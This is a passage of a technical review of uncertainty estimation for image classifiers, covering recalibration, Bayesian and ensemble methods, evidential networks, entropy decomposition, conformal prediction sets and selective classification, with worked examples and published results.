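Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies both overall and within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, as "old scanner" and "patients over 70" do. The usual procedure looks for a group and a level of confidence where probabilities and frequencies differ by more than a set tolerance, shifts those probabilities, and repeats until it finds no such case. This guarantee covers even the worst-off group in the collection. But Lavi and colleagues point out that someone has to specify the collection in advance, and that the method may overlook any group outside it. For example, if the collection omits the old scanner, the probabilities for its images could still be wrong even when they match frequencies overall.

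Checking confidence in more groups requires more labelled images. Measuring an accuracy of about 80% to within five points, with the usual 95% certainty, takes about 250 images. Twenty separate groups with ten levels of confidence each would need 50,000, if the images were spread evenly. For comparison, Guo and colleagues had 2,897 held-out images of birds. Overlapping groups can share images, which reduces the total, but hospitals often worry most about rare groups, which have few images.

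Lavi and colleagues instead let the network's own features suggest the groups. For an image network, they take the values just before the final layer and sort the held-out images into a few clusters, four by default. Each cluster gets its own temperature or Platt correction. A penalty keeps these close to the overall correction unless the data clearly call for a difference, which limits the harm from small clusters. A new image can belong partly to several clusters, with more weight on the nearest:

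corrected probability = Σ w_k × c_k(original probability)

Here w_k is the image's weight in cluster k and c_k is that cluster's correction. If an image belongs 70% to a cluster that changes a confidence of 0.8 to 0.95 and 30% to one that changes it to 0.65, its corrected confidence is 0.86. Two images with identical logits can now receive different probabilities.

In theory, knowing the cluster can never worsen the best possible squared error. With limited held-out images, the gain depends on whether the clusters match real differences in reliability, and so far it has been small. On the tabular data, Platt scaling lowered the average NLL from 0.376 to 0.300, and the clustered version lowered it to 0.298. The best clustered correction did better than the best overall correction in all 36 comparisons, but the median reduction was about 0.24%.

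Lavi and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 on blood cells, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and say the gains were larger and more consistent on tabular data than elsewhere. The method also requires access to the network's internal values, which a company that rents a classifier over the internet may not have. If a network represents scans from the old and the new scanner in much the same way, clustering won't separate them.

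## The view that one probability cannot express what a model does not know

A correction after training changes a classifier's probabilities, but each image still gets a single list of them. Bayesian researchers consider a single list insufficient, even if every probability matches the observed frequency. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" and "wolf" 0.5 each for two photographs. One is an ambiguous picture of a grey animal at dusk, and the other clearly shows a dog breed missing from the training images. The uncertainty is aleatoric for the first photograph and epistemic for the second, but the two lists of probabilities are identical.

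The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes a similar example about a weather forecaster. She can be certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or she can estimate it at 20% and be very unsure of that estimate because she has little data. The survey concedes that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who is forced to decide. If a doctor must choose a treatment immediately, she needs only the probability of disease. The source matters if she can first take another scan when the image is ambiguous, or ask a specialist when the classifier had few training examples of the condition. It also matters to developers deciding which images to collect and label next.

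### Averaging over plausible networks

Training normally ends with one setting of a network's parameters, although many other settings would fit the training images about as well. Bayesian model averaging, which MacKay recommended for classifiers in 1992, uses all of them and weights each by its probability given the training data:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the image, y is a class, D is the training data and w is a setting of the parameters. The weights p(w | D), called the posterior, are high for settings that fit the training labels and seemed plausible beforehand.

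Suppose only three settings are plausible, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. For the dusk photograph, all three give "dog" a probability of 0.5, so the average is 0.5. For the unfamiliar breed, they give 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, so the average is 0.45 + 0.03 + 0.02, which is also 0.5. Because the averages are equal, one has to look at how widely the predictions spread around them to tell the two cases apart. With more training data, fewer settings remain plausible and the spread shrinks.

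Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network with millions of parameters. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes two long-standing approximations. Variational inference learns a mean and a spread for each parameter instead of a single value, which doubles the number of values to learn. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws samples from the posterior. It is more faithful, but it takes a lot of computation and is sensitive to how the user sets it up. Researchers who ran a very computationally intensive version of it as a reference found that approximations requiring less computation often differed from it substantially.

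### Cheaper substitutes

Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, needs no extra training if the network already uses dropout. Developers normally turn dropout off after training. If they leave it on, each run switches off a different random set of units and gives slightly different probabilities. The user runs the same image through the network about ten times, averages the results and uses their spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani interpreted the runs as approximate samples from the posterior.

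Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017. Their method trains several networks of the same design from different random starting values, and these networks usually arrive at different solutions, whereas dropout only varies a single solution. Gillis and Trappenberg think networks with separate solutions give the strongest uncertainty estimates. But the computation needed for training usually limits an ensemble to five or ten members. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues warn in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) that so few members give a coarse picture of the plausible predictions and will miss the rarer ones.

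Distance-aware networks need only one run per image. They compare the image's features, which are the values in a late layer, with those of the training images. DUQ measures the distance from these features to a central point for each class, while DDU estimates how densely the training images fill the surrounding region of feature space. SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training examples. All three methods fail if the network gives an unfamiliar image nearly the same features as a familiar one. To reduce this risk, SNGP and DDU limit how much each layer can stretch distances, which in residual networks also helps keep the features of different images apart.

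Evidential networks, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, also need one run. The network outputs a positive number α for each class, and these numbers describe a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities. If α₀ is their sum and K is the number of classes, then

predicted probability of class k = α_k / α₀

epistemic uncertainty = K / α₀

For the photograph at dusk, a network that has learned from many similarly ambiguous photographs should output something like (50, 50), which gives each class a probability of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.02. For the unfamiliar breed, it should output (1, 1), which also gives each class a probability of 0.5 but with an uncertainty of 1.

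| Method | Training | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | No extra training if the network uses dropout | About 10 |
| Deep ensemble | One full training per member | One per member |
| Distance-aware network | One training, usually with a modified network | 1 |
| Evidential network | One training, with a different loss | 1 |

### Splitting the entropy

Several predictions for one image still have to become a number that somebody can act on. The usual method starts from entropy, measured here in bits by taking logarithms to base 2. Let p_mk be the probability that member m of an ensemble gives to class k, and let p̄_k be the mean over all M members. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean prediction:

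total = −Σ_k p̄_k log p̄_k

The average entropy of the members serves as the aleatoric part:

average = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log p_mk

Because p̄_k is the mean of the p_mk, one can write the total as −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log p̄_k. Subtracting the average entropy from this leaves

disagreement = (1/M) Σ_m Σ_k p_mk log(p_mk / p̄_k)

For each member, the inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its prediction and the mean prediction. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The disagreement term therefore measures how far the members' predictions are from their mean, and it serves as the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

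| Two members' predictions | Mean | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

If both members of an ensemble predict (0.5, 0.5) for "dog" and "wolf", all the uncertainty counts as ambiguity. If one gives "dog" a probability of 1 and the other gives "wolf" a probability of 1, it all counts as lack of knowledge. The mean prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so recalibrating the mean cannot distinguish them.

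### Results on images

Many of the published comparisons use small images and older networks. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (Ni, Houssineau and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 16-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, with the evidential figures taken from an earlier paper. The ranking score in the last column is high when right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores about the same as the network's accuracy.

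| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 82.8% | 65.9% | 92.0 |
| DUQ | 88.8% | 57.9% | 84.3 |
| Evidential network (2018) | 83.6% | 45.9% | 91.3 |
| Evidential network (2025 version) | 91.2% | 69.4% | 94.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.8% | 75.5% | 94.9 |

The ensemble was best in every column. The original evidential network classified fewer than half of the CIFAR-100 images correctly but was good at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Mucsányi and colleagues found that evidential networks on ImageNet also predicted their own mistakes unusually well but were less accurate. That advantage disappeared when they compared methods at similar accuracy. Most other methods, including ensembles and dropout, came within 0.014 of an ordinary network on the same test, where chance scores 0.5 and a perfect score is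 1.

CIFAR results are a poor guide to larger tasks. On nine of the thirteen tasks that Mucsányi and colleagues tried, the methods ranked very differently on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They left DUQ out of the ImageNet comparison because it had memory and stability problems. When Ni and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on photographs of 200 bird species, the ordinary version classified 47.2% of the test images correctly, the dropout version 40.4% and the DUQ version 1.6%.

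In *Torch-Uncertainty*, Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025) trained the same vision transformer on ImageNet three times and averaged the copies' predictions. They also tested two methods that need less compute, packed ensembles and MIMO, which fit several small networks inside one. They evaluated the models on selective classification as well.

| Model | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Error on the most confident 80% | Answer rate at 5% error |
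|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single transformer | 80.7% | 0.71 | 0.01 | 9.8% | 64.2% |
| Ensemble of three | 82.2% | 0.65 | 0.03 | 8.5% | 67.6% |
| Ensemble, temperature-scaled | 82.2% | 0.65 | 0.01 | 8.5% | 67.9% |
| Packed ensemble | 79.2% | 0.78 | 0.01 | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| MIMO | 80.6% | 0.72 | 0.02 | 9.6% | 65.7% |

(Lafage and colleagues label the ECE values as percentages, but they only make sense as fractions.)

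The full ensemble is more accurate than the single transformer and has a lower NLL, but its ECE is higher until temperature scaling corrects it, so an ensemble still needs recalibration. Its better results in selective classification also come largely from its higher accuracy. When each model abstains on its least confident fifth of the images, the single transformer avoids about 59% of its errors and the ensemble about 62%, so the ensemble ranks its predictions by confidence only slightly better.

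Three transformers also require three times as much computation as one, and Abe and colleagues objected to ensembles in 2022 because a developer could use the same computation for a single larger network. Lafage and colleagues didn't test a larger transformer, so we can't tell from their results whether it would have done as well. They did, however, run a relevant test on networks trained to label every pixel in images of driving scenes. A single network labelled 93.59% of the pixels correctly and an ensemble of four labelled 94.29%. A packed ensemble with a quarter of the full ensemble's parameters, or about as many as one network, labelled 93.65%. Most of the gain in accuracy disappeared when the ensemble was limited to the size of one network, which suggests that much of it came from extra capacity.

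Someone who wants to separate the two kinds of uncertainty can reply that a larger network still has no ensemble members that could disagree with each other. This is a good reply only if disagreement contains information that the average entropy doesn't.

### Whether disagreement adds information

Mucsányi and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with twelve methods that produce several predictions or a distribution over them. The rank correlation between the two parts of the entropy was at least 0.78 for every method and reached 0.99, where 1 would mean that both parts put the images in the same order. If the parts measured different things, many images would score high on one and low on the other. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and networks therefore also learn less about them, but they estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most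 0.45.

Part of the rest may come from softmax itself. Suppose two members of an ensemble differ by 2 in the logit for "dog" against "wolf". If their logits are 1 and −1, they give "dog" probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and the disagreement is 0.16 bits. If their logits are 6 and 4, the probabilities are 0.998 and 0.982, and the disagreement is 0.005 bits. The average entropy also falls, from 0.84 to 0.08 bits. So both parts shrink as the mean confidence rises, even though the difference in logits stays the same.

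Mucsányi and colleagues found a better pair of estimates by using two separate methods. They took one from an ordinary network's softmax uncertainty and the other from the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. The correlation between the two was 0.15. A random number would also have a low correlation with softmax uncertainty, but the Mahalanobis distance was useful for recognising corrupted images and contained almost no information about ambiguity. The Mahalanobis method had an unfair advantage, however, because it was the only one trained on the same kind and strength of corruption as in the test. The high correlations also come from networks trained on more than a million images, which leave less epistemic uncertainty. The two parts may separate better when there is little training data.

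Ensemble disagreement can also reflect choices that have nothing to do with the images. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) analyses a simplified ensemble whose members all fit the training data exactly. Their predictions for a new input differ only because of their random starting values. The variance of these predictions is proportional to the square of the scale of the starting values, so doubling the scale quadruples the apparent epistemic uncertainty without any change in the data. Real deep ensembles are more complicated, but this result is a reason not to treat their disagreement as an absolute measure of ignorance.

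### A test with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of each class for a photograph, so it is hard to check whether a method has the right amount of uncertainty. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, avoided this problem by using a known formula to generate two-dimensional points in two classes. They trained six methods on between 250 and 10,000 points. Four were deep-learning methods: Monte Carlo dropout, an evidential network, an ordinary ensemble and an ensemble with a loss that encourages disagreement. The other two were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, which are Bayesian methods that don't use neural networks.

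All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where training points were plentiful. Far from those points, the deep-learning methods mostly gave one class a probability close to 1, with an uncertainty close to zero. The Gaussian process gave about 0.5 with high uncertainty, as one would want from a model without evidence. With more training data, average uncertainty on ordinary test points fell or stayed the same for every method except the evidential network, where it rose.

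The networks used ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero. Far enough out in any direction, a ReLU network becomes a linear function of its input, so its logits usually keep growing with distance. A logit of 2 that grows in proportion to distance reaches 20 at ten times the distance, which raises the confidence from 0.88 to more than 0.99999999. If ensemble members predict the same class at the edge of the training data, their predictions will therefore become more and more alike beyond it, where none of them had any training examples. Replacing ReLU with a bounded function helped only sometimes.

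Grefsrud and colleagues conclude that none of the deep-learning methods consistently reflected missing evidence, but they warn against generalising beyond their data. That warning matters for photographs, because the study's most distant test points lay at least 700 units from the centre, while most training points lay within about 30. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so a photograph can't be unfamiliar in quite this way, and they suggest that the methods may work better on bounded data. The Bayesian alternatives also had flaws. The mixture model's probabilities far from the data drifted towards 1 as the training set grew, and such methods are notoriously hard to apply to inputs with many dimensions.

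### Evidence or a training penalty

The evidential network's rising uncertainty fits a more general criticism. Its training photographs come with class labels but not with correct values of α, even though the α values look like counts of evidence. According to Young's summary, Bengs and colleagues proved in 2022 that minimising a loss doesn't reward a network for reporting this kind of uncertainty faithfully.

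A common evidential loss averages the squared error over the Dirichlet distribution, which gives the squared error of the mean prediction plus the distribution's variance. Suppose half of the photographs of a certain kind show dogs and half show wolves. Outputs of α = (1, 1) and α = (50, 50) both have the correct mean, but the variance adds 0.167 to the loss for (1, 1) and only 0.005 for (50, 50). The loss would be lower still for (500, 500), whether the network had seen ten such photographs or ten thousand. Developers add a penalty to hold the α values down, so the strength of the penalty helps determine how much evidence the network appears to have.

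Later versions change the penalty or add an estimate of how common similar images are. Ni and colleagues say these versions still lack a principled connection to epistemic uncertainty, and they propose replacing probability with possibility theory. Probabilities must sum to 1, whereas possibilities only need a maximum of 1. Someone with no information can therefore give every prediction a possibility of 1, which rules nothing out.

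The DAPPr method rates a setting of the network's parameters as more possible the lower its training loss, and gives the best setting a possibility of 1. A prediction for an image is as possible as the best-fitting setting that produces it. If one setting classifies an unfamiliar breed as a dog and another classifies it as a wolf, and both fit the training images equally well, the two predictions are equally possible. DAPPr therefore searches for the best-fitting setting behind each prediction instead of averaging over all settings.

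The network again outputs an α for each class. For two classes with equal values (a, a), the possibility that the true probability of "dog" is p is

(4p(1 − p))^a

With a = 2, a probability of 0.6 has a possibility of 0.92, so the network's output hardly rules it out. With a = 50, its possibility falls to 0.13.

Searching through all networks for every prediction would still take too long, so Ni and colleagues assume that a large network can fit any single training image without changing its predictions for the others. The target for each training image then depends only on that image's own label, and the method becomes about ten lines of code that replace the usual loss. But the method was supposed to detect a lack of similar images, and these targets do not depend on the other training images. A penalty on the α values of wrong classes again helps determine how certain the network becomes.

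DAPPr reached an accuracy of 92.0% on CIFAR-10 and 70.9% on CIFAR-100, better than any of the evidential networks in the comparison but below the ensemble's 93.8% and 75.5%. It needs only one run per image, which makes it attractive where an ensemble takes too much compute. These results show that DAPPr works well as a training method, but not that its uncertainty falls at the right rate as evidence accumulates. Checking that would require a test with known probabilities, like that of Grefsrud and colleagues.

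### Whether the distinction holds

Some researchers object to the distinction itself, or at least to the usual way of measuring it. Wimmer and colleagues compare two states of belief about the probability that a photograph shows a dog. In the first, every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, which is the standard way to represent complete ignorance. In the second, the probability is either 0 or 1, and both are equally plausible. The entropy split gives only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty for the first, but 1 bit for the second, which rules out every value between 0 and 1. Wimmer and colleagues think complete ignorance should have the highest value.

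One can defend the formula by taking disagreement to measure only how much a single label is expected to reveal about the true probability. Someone who is sure the probability is either 0 or 1 learns which from one label, whereas someone who considers every value between 0 and 1 plausible learns little. Read this way, the formula is consistent, but it doesn't measure ignorance. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* takes a similar position on using the formula to choose new training data.

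*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also argues that researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities. "Aleatoric" can mean the randomness in the training labels, the randomness in the test labels, the average entropy of an ensemble or the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training data. The values of these quantities can all differ. The average entropy is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain, and can be a very poor one, because it depends on what the current network has learned so far.

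The paper instead proposes defining uncertainty by the decision to be made, as the loss expected from the best available action. Reducible uncertainty is the part of that loss that new data would remove. If the loss is NLL, the uncertainty is the entropy. If every wrong label incurs the same loss and a right one incurs none, the best action is to choose the most likely class, and the uncertainty is one minus the confidence. With that loss, the ordinary confidence, if correct, gives all the uncertainty that matters for the immediate decision, and a second number is useful only for deciding whether to get more data.

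Whether new data reduce uncertainty also depends on where they come from. Young describes two kinds of input, which one can picture as photographs of type A and type B. A coin toss decides each type A label. Type B photographs either all show dogs or all show wolves, but nobody knows which. If the training set contains only type A, the exact entropy split assigns a full bit of epistemic uncertainty to a type B photograph. A million more type A photographs wouldn't reduce it, but a single labelled type B photograph would remove it. This uncertainty is therefore epistemic under the usual measure, but it doesn't fit the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more training data would reduce.

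Young proposes a separate category for uncertainty that only data from a different source can reduce. Young accepts that "more data" was always meant to include data of the right kind, but points out that developers often act as if more of the same data were enough. Without the separate category, a hospital whose classifier is unsure about scans from a new scanner might label thousands more from the old one and learn nothing useful. Labelling a mixture of old and new scans can also be slow. In Young's example with slightly noisy labels, the number of images needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share from the new source, so if only 1% of the scans came from the new scanner, the hospital would need about a hundred times as many as if all of them did.

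## The view that a classifier should list several labels or abstain

Someone has to turn the numbers a classifier reports for an image into a decision, and some researchers would build part of that decision into the output. In one proposal, the classifier returns a prediction set, which is a list of labels long enough to contain the true one at a chosen rate. In the other, selective classification, it abstains when its confidence is low. Both usually start from softmax probabilities, but these don't need to be calibrated, because the developer can set the cut-off using the classifier's results on held-out labelled images.

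### How conformal prediction builds a set

Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, is the standard way to build prediction sets. The developer runs the trained classifier on held-out images and gives each image a score of one minus the probability of its true label. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe this score as the canonical choice. A high score means that the classifier considered the true label unlikely. For n held-out images and a target coverage of 1 − α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

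k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 999 images and a target of 90%, k is 900. Suppose the 900th smallest score is 0.92. The set then includes every label with a score of at most 0.92, which means a probability of at least 0.08. If the classifier gives a new photograph probabilities of 0.70 for dog, 0.15 for wolf, 0.10 for fox and 0.05 for coyote, it returns dog, wolf and fox. If it gives dog a probability of 0.97, it returns only dog.

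A short proof shows that these sets have 90% coverage. If the new image and the 999 held-out images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the score of the new image's true label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all 1,000 scores. If its rank is 900 or lower, at most 899 held-out scores are smaller, so it is no higher than the 900th smallest held-out score and the true label is in the set. This happens with probability 900/1,000, or 90%, and ties can only raise the figure.

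Images drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable, but the guarantee no longer applies if later images come from a different source. The 90% coverage is also an average over possible held-out samples. With a particular sample of 999 images, actual coverage will usually lie between 88% and 92%.

The proof does not require the classifier to be accurate. A classifier that assigned its probabilities at random would also reach 90% coverage, but its sets would contain about 90% of all the labels. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the sets are small.

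### Adapting the sets to the image

Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020) point out in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* that a single probability cut-off treats easy and hard images unequally. Suppose a classifier's probabilities are exactly right and it lists every label with a probability of at least 0.08. An easy image with 0.93 for one label and 0.07 for another gets a set of one label, which is correct 93% of the time. A hard image with 0.05 for each of twenty labels gets an empty set, which never includes the correct label.

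Their adaptive score is the total probability of all labels from the most likely one down to the true one. For the photograph above, the scores of dog, wolf, fox and coyote are 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00. The developer again takes the 900th smallest score of the held-out images as the threshold, and with a threshold of 0.96 the set is dog, wolf and fox. The hard image with twenty equally likely labels would now get a set of 19. (The published version counts only a random fraction of each label's own probability, which keeps coverage from exceeding the target.)

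On ImageNet the adaptive sets turned out to be long. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, explain that a network gives hundreds of unlikely classes tiny probabilities, whose order is mostly noise. If the true label of some held-out images lies far down this list, the threshold must be high enough to include it, and that lets a long tail of labels into other images' sets. They therefore add a penalty to the score:

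score = adaptive score + λ × (number of places below rank r)

Here λ and r are numbers chosen in advance. With λ = 0.1 and r = 2, the penalty adds 1 to the score of a label ranked twelfth, so that label rarely enters a set. The proof of coverage is unchanged because the held-out scores include the same penalty.

The table shows the average number of labels at 90% coverage for four networks. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 20,000 ImageNet photographs to set the threshold and another 20,000 to test it, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

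| Network | Accuracy | Fixed-length list | Adaptive set | Adaptive set with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 2.42 | 19.7 | 2.00 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 2.63 | 10.4 | 2.11 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 5.72 | 16.2 | 4.43 |
| Inception | 69.5% | 6.30 | 89.1 | 5.32 |

The penalty makes the sets several times shorter than the plain adaptive ones. The reduction is much smaller relative to a fixed-length list, which gives every image almost the same number of labels. It is about 20% for ResNet-152. But the length of a conformal set can also show which images are hard, unlike the length of a fixed-length list.

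### Coverage on average and coverage for the hard images

A coverage of 90% is an average over all images. If the label sets contain the true label for 95% of the easy images and 70% of the hard ones, and four fifths of the images are easy, overall coverage is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70, or 90%. A hospital could therefore get the 90% coverage it asked for even though the sets omit the correct diagnosis for 30% of its difficult scans.

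Angelopoulos and colleagues found such differences when they sorted ResNet-152's sets by length:

| Labels in the set | Coverage, no penalty | Coverage, λ = 0.001 | Coverage, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 88% | 88% | 92% |
| 2 to 3 | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| 4 to 6 | 91% | 92% | 89% |
| 7 to 10 | 93% | 93% | 71% |
| 11 to 100 | 94% | 93% | 59% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 97% | 90% | No such sets |

Without a penalty, the method covers hard images more often than necessary and easy ones slightly too rarely. The stronger penalty reverses this. Its 1,436 sets of 7 to 10 labels contain the true label only 71% of the time (the 59% below it is based on 22 sets). So its sets are smaller partly because they miss the true label more often on hard images. The weaker penalty keeps coverage fairly even, but its sets average about seven labels, compared with fewer than three for the stronger one.

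No method can guarantee the chosen coverage for every individual image without further assumptions about the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues also doubt that this is the right goal for photographs with one clear label. A perfect classifier always picks the right label, so it could only have exactly 90% coverage on each image by returning an empty set one time in ten. They suggest aiming instead for the chosen coverage among sets of each size, which a table like the one above can show.

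Another reply is to guarantee coverage for each class. The developer computes a separate threshold for "wolf" from held-out images of wolves, and does the same for every other class. At 90% coverage, each class needs at least nine held-out images, because with eight, k is 9 and there is no ninth score. A class with fewer than nine images has to go into every set, so the sets would become very long for a collection with many rare diseases or species.

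*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) seeks a compromise by adjusting the scores for how common each class is. It tests the resulting label sets on two simulated users. One is an expert who picks the true label whenever it is in the set, so her accuracy equals the coverage. The other guesses at random among the listed labels. Compared with ordinary conformal sets, the adjusted sets raised accuracy on the worst-served classes and lowered it only slightly on the best-served ones. Real users presumably fall between these two, but finding out where would require an experiment.

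### Whether sets help people decide

Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 450 paid participants and three tasks, one of which used images. In that task, people saw a photograph of a household object from an awkward angle for 0.22 seconds and chose among 20 labels. One group had no help, another saw a CLIP model's three most likely labels, and a third saw a conformal set. The lists of three contained the true label 95.0% of the time and the conformal sets 94.1%, but the conformal sets averaged only 1.68 labels.

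Participants with conformal sets were more accurate than those with lists of three labels (p = 0.01) and those without help. The lists of three did not help significantly. Conformal sets also did better in the two text tasks, but none of the displays consistently saved time. Most of the benefit came from sets with a single label. When the researchers switched to a weaker model, which was right on 61% of the photographs instead of 83%, fewer sets had a single label and the sets helped less. In classes that the model handled badly, such as bandages and batteries, people with sets tended to do worse than people without help.

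Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, got a less favourable result from 600 participants. Each participant labelled 16 ImageNet photographs, 12 of which the researchers had heavily corrupted with blur, snow or frost. Participants saw either no prediction, the top label with its probability, the top ten labels with their probabilities, or a conformal set. On easy, uncorrupted photographs, participants who saw conformal sets were no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate, than those who saw the other two kinds of prediction. On corrupted photographs, the sets had some advantage, especially when they were short.

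The two trials are compatible, because they compared the sets with different alternatives. Cresswell and colleagues deliberately left out the probabilities and the order of the labels, so people could not tell from a list of three how sure the model was. In the other trial, the competing displays included probabilities, and the network was well calibrated on ordinary photographs. People who could already see a good confidence score gained nothing from a set, but that score was less reliable on the corrupted photographs. The number of possible labels may also matter. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and almost 5% of the sets for ordinary photographs had more than 100 labels, which few people would read through.

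Coverage may also be the wrong thing to optimise if the aim is to help people. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes a method that builds each set greedily, one label at a time. People were more accurate with these sets than with standard conformal sets. An earlier experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez suggests that people do better when they must choose from the set, provided the model is well calibrated. Doctors are unlikely to accept such a restriction, and neither Cresswell and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested doctors.

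### Answering only when confident

Selective classification is older than conformal prediction. Under Chow's reject rule, which he published in its best-known form in 1970, a classifier answers only if its highest probability is at least 1 − d, where d is the loss from abstaining divided by the loss from a wrong answer. Chow showed that if the probabilities are the true ones, no other rule makes fewer errors at the same answer rate.

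A risk–coverage curve shows how well a real classifier does this. It plots the error rate among the answered images (the risk) against the answer rate (the coverage). The classifier from the first ECE example made 50 errors on the 500 images at a confidence of 0.95, 90 on the 300 at 0.80, and 80 on the 200 at 0.60. If it answers only the first group, its answer rate is 50% and its risk is 10%. If it also answers the second group, its answer rate rises to 80% and its risk to 17.5%. If it answers every image, its risk is 22%.

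Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. Here the area is about 0.13. If the classifier kept the same labels but had equal confidence in all of them, its risk would be 22% at any answer rate, and the area would be 0.22. A perfect ranking, with all 220 errors last, would give an area of 0.03. The area falls when accuracy rises, so one classifier can have a smaller area than another without ranking its answers any better. The measure also gives equal weight to every answer rate, including ones that no clinic would use.

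A user will usually want a guarantee about the risk itself. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed a method that takes a maximum risk, such as 2%, and searches for the lowest confidence cut-off that satisfies it. A risk below 2% on held-out images isn't enough, because it could be luck. Suppose the classifier answers 1,000 held-out images at some cut-off and gets 7 wrong. If its true error rate were 2%, the chance of 7 or fewer errors would be less than one in a thousand, so one can be 99.9% sure that the true rate is below 2%. Because the method tries several cut-offs, it makes the test for each one stricter. On ImageNet, Geifman and El-Yaniv could guarantee a top-5 error of 2% with 99.9% probability while the classifier answered almost 60% of the images.

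This guarantee applies to the images the classifier answers, which is what a user of a selective classifier needs, whereas the conformal guarantee applies to all images. A conformal predictor with 90% coverage over all images may be right less than 90% of the time if it answers only when the set has a single label. For ResNet-152 without a penalty, sets with at most one label contained the true label only 88% of the time.

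### Plain confidence against specialised scores

Many researchers have looked for a better signal than softmax confidence for deciding when to abstain. Some train a second network to predict the first one's mistakes, some add an "abstain" output, and others use Monte Carlo dropout or the distance from the training images. Jaeger and colleagues compared such methods on ordinary test images, shifted images and images from unknown classes, and found that plain softmax confidence did best overall. They blame the field's habit of testing each new score on its own task with its own measure.

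A score that is good at recognising unknown images may not be good at predicting mistakes. A photograph of a wolf-like dog may resemble hundreds of training images, so its distance from the training data is not unusual. The softmax probabilities of "dog" and "wolf" may still be close, which warns the user that the predicted label could be wrong.

A developer who wants better abstention may gain more from changing the network than from changing the confidence score. Among the 523 ImageNet classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested, one vision transformer reached 99% accuracy when it answered 47% of the images and 95% when it answered 80%. EfficientNet-V2-XL never reached either accuracy, although both networks used ordinary softmax confidence.

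Temperature scaling usually does little for abstention, even when it repairs calibration. With two classes, it never changes which of two images has the higher confidence. A clinic that refers its least confident 20% of scans will refer the same ones as before. If the clinic uses a fixed cut-off of 0.90, a temperature of 2 will make it refer more scans, but it can get the old selection back by moving the cut-off to 0.75. (For the same reason, calibration hardly mattered in Minderer and colleagues' comparison of abstention costs, which fixed the answer rate.)

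With more than two classes, temperature scaling can somewhat change the order in which predictions are ranked by confidence. For the ensemble of three vision transformers that Lafage and colleagues tested, it corrected the calibration but lowered the area under the risk–coverage curve only from 0.0444 to 0.0441. The effect may be larger for some networks, since Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, cite earlier evidence that temperature scaling improves ranking and selective performance.

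### Giving a less specific answer

When a classifier abstains, it discards any partial information it has about the label. Goren and colleagues give the example of a brain scan for which a classifier assigns a probability of 0.33 to each of three kinds of malignant tumour. With a cut-off of 0.5 it would abstain, although the total probability it assigns to a malignant tumour is 0.99. They propose that it output "malignant" instead.

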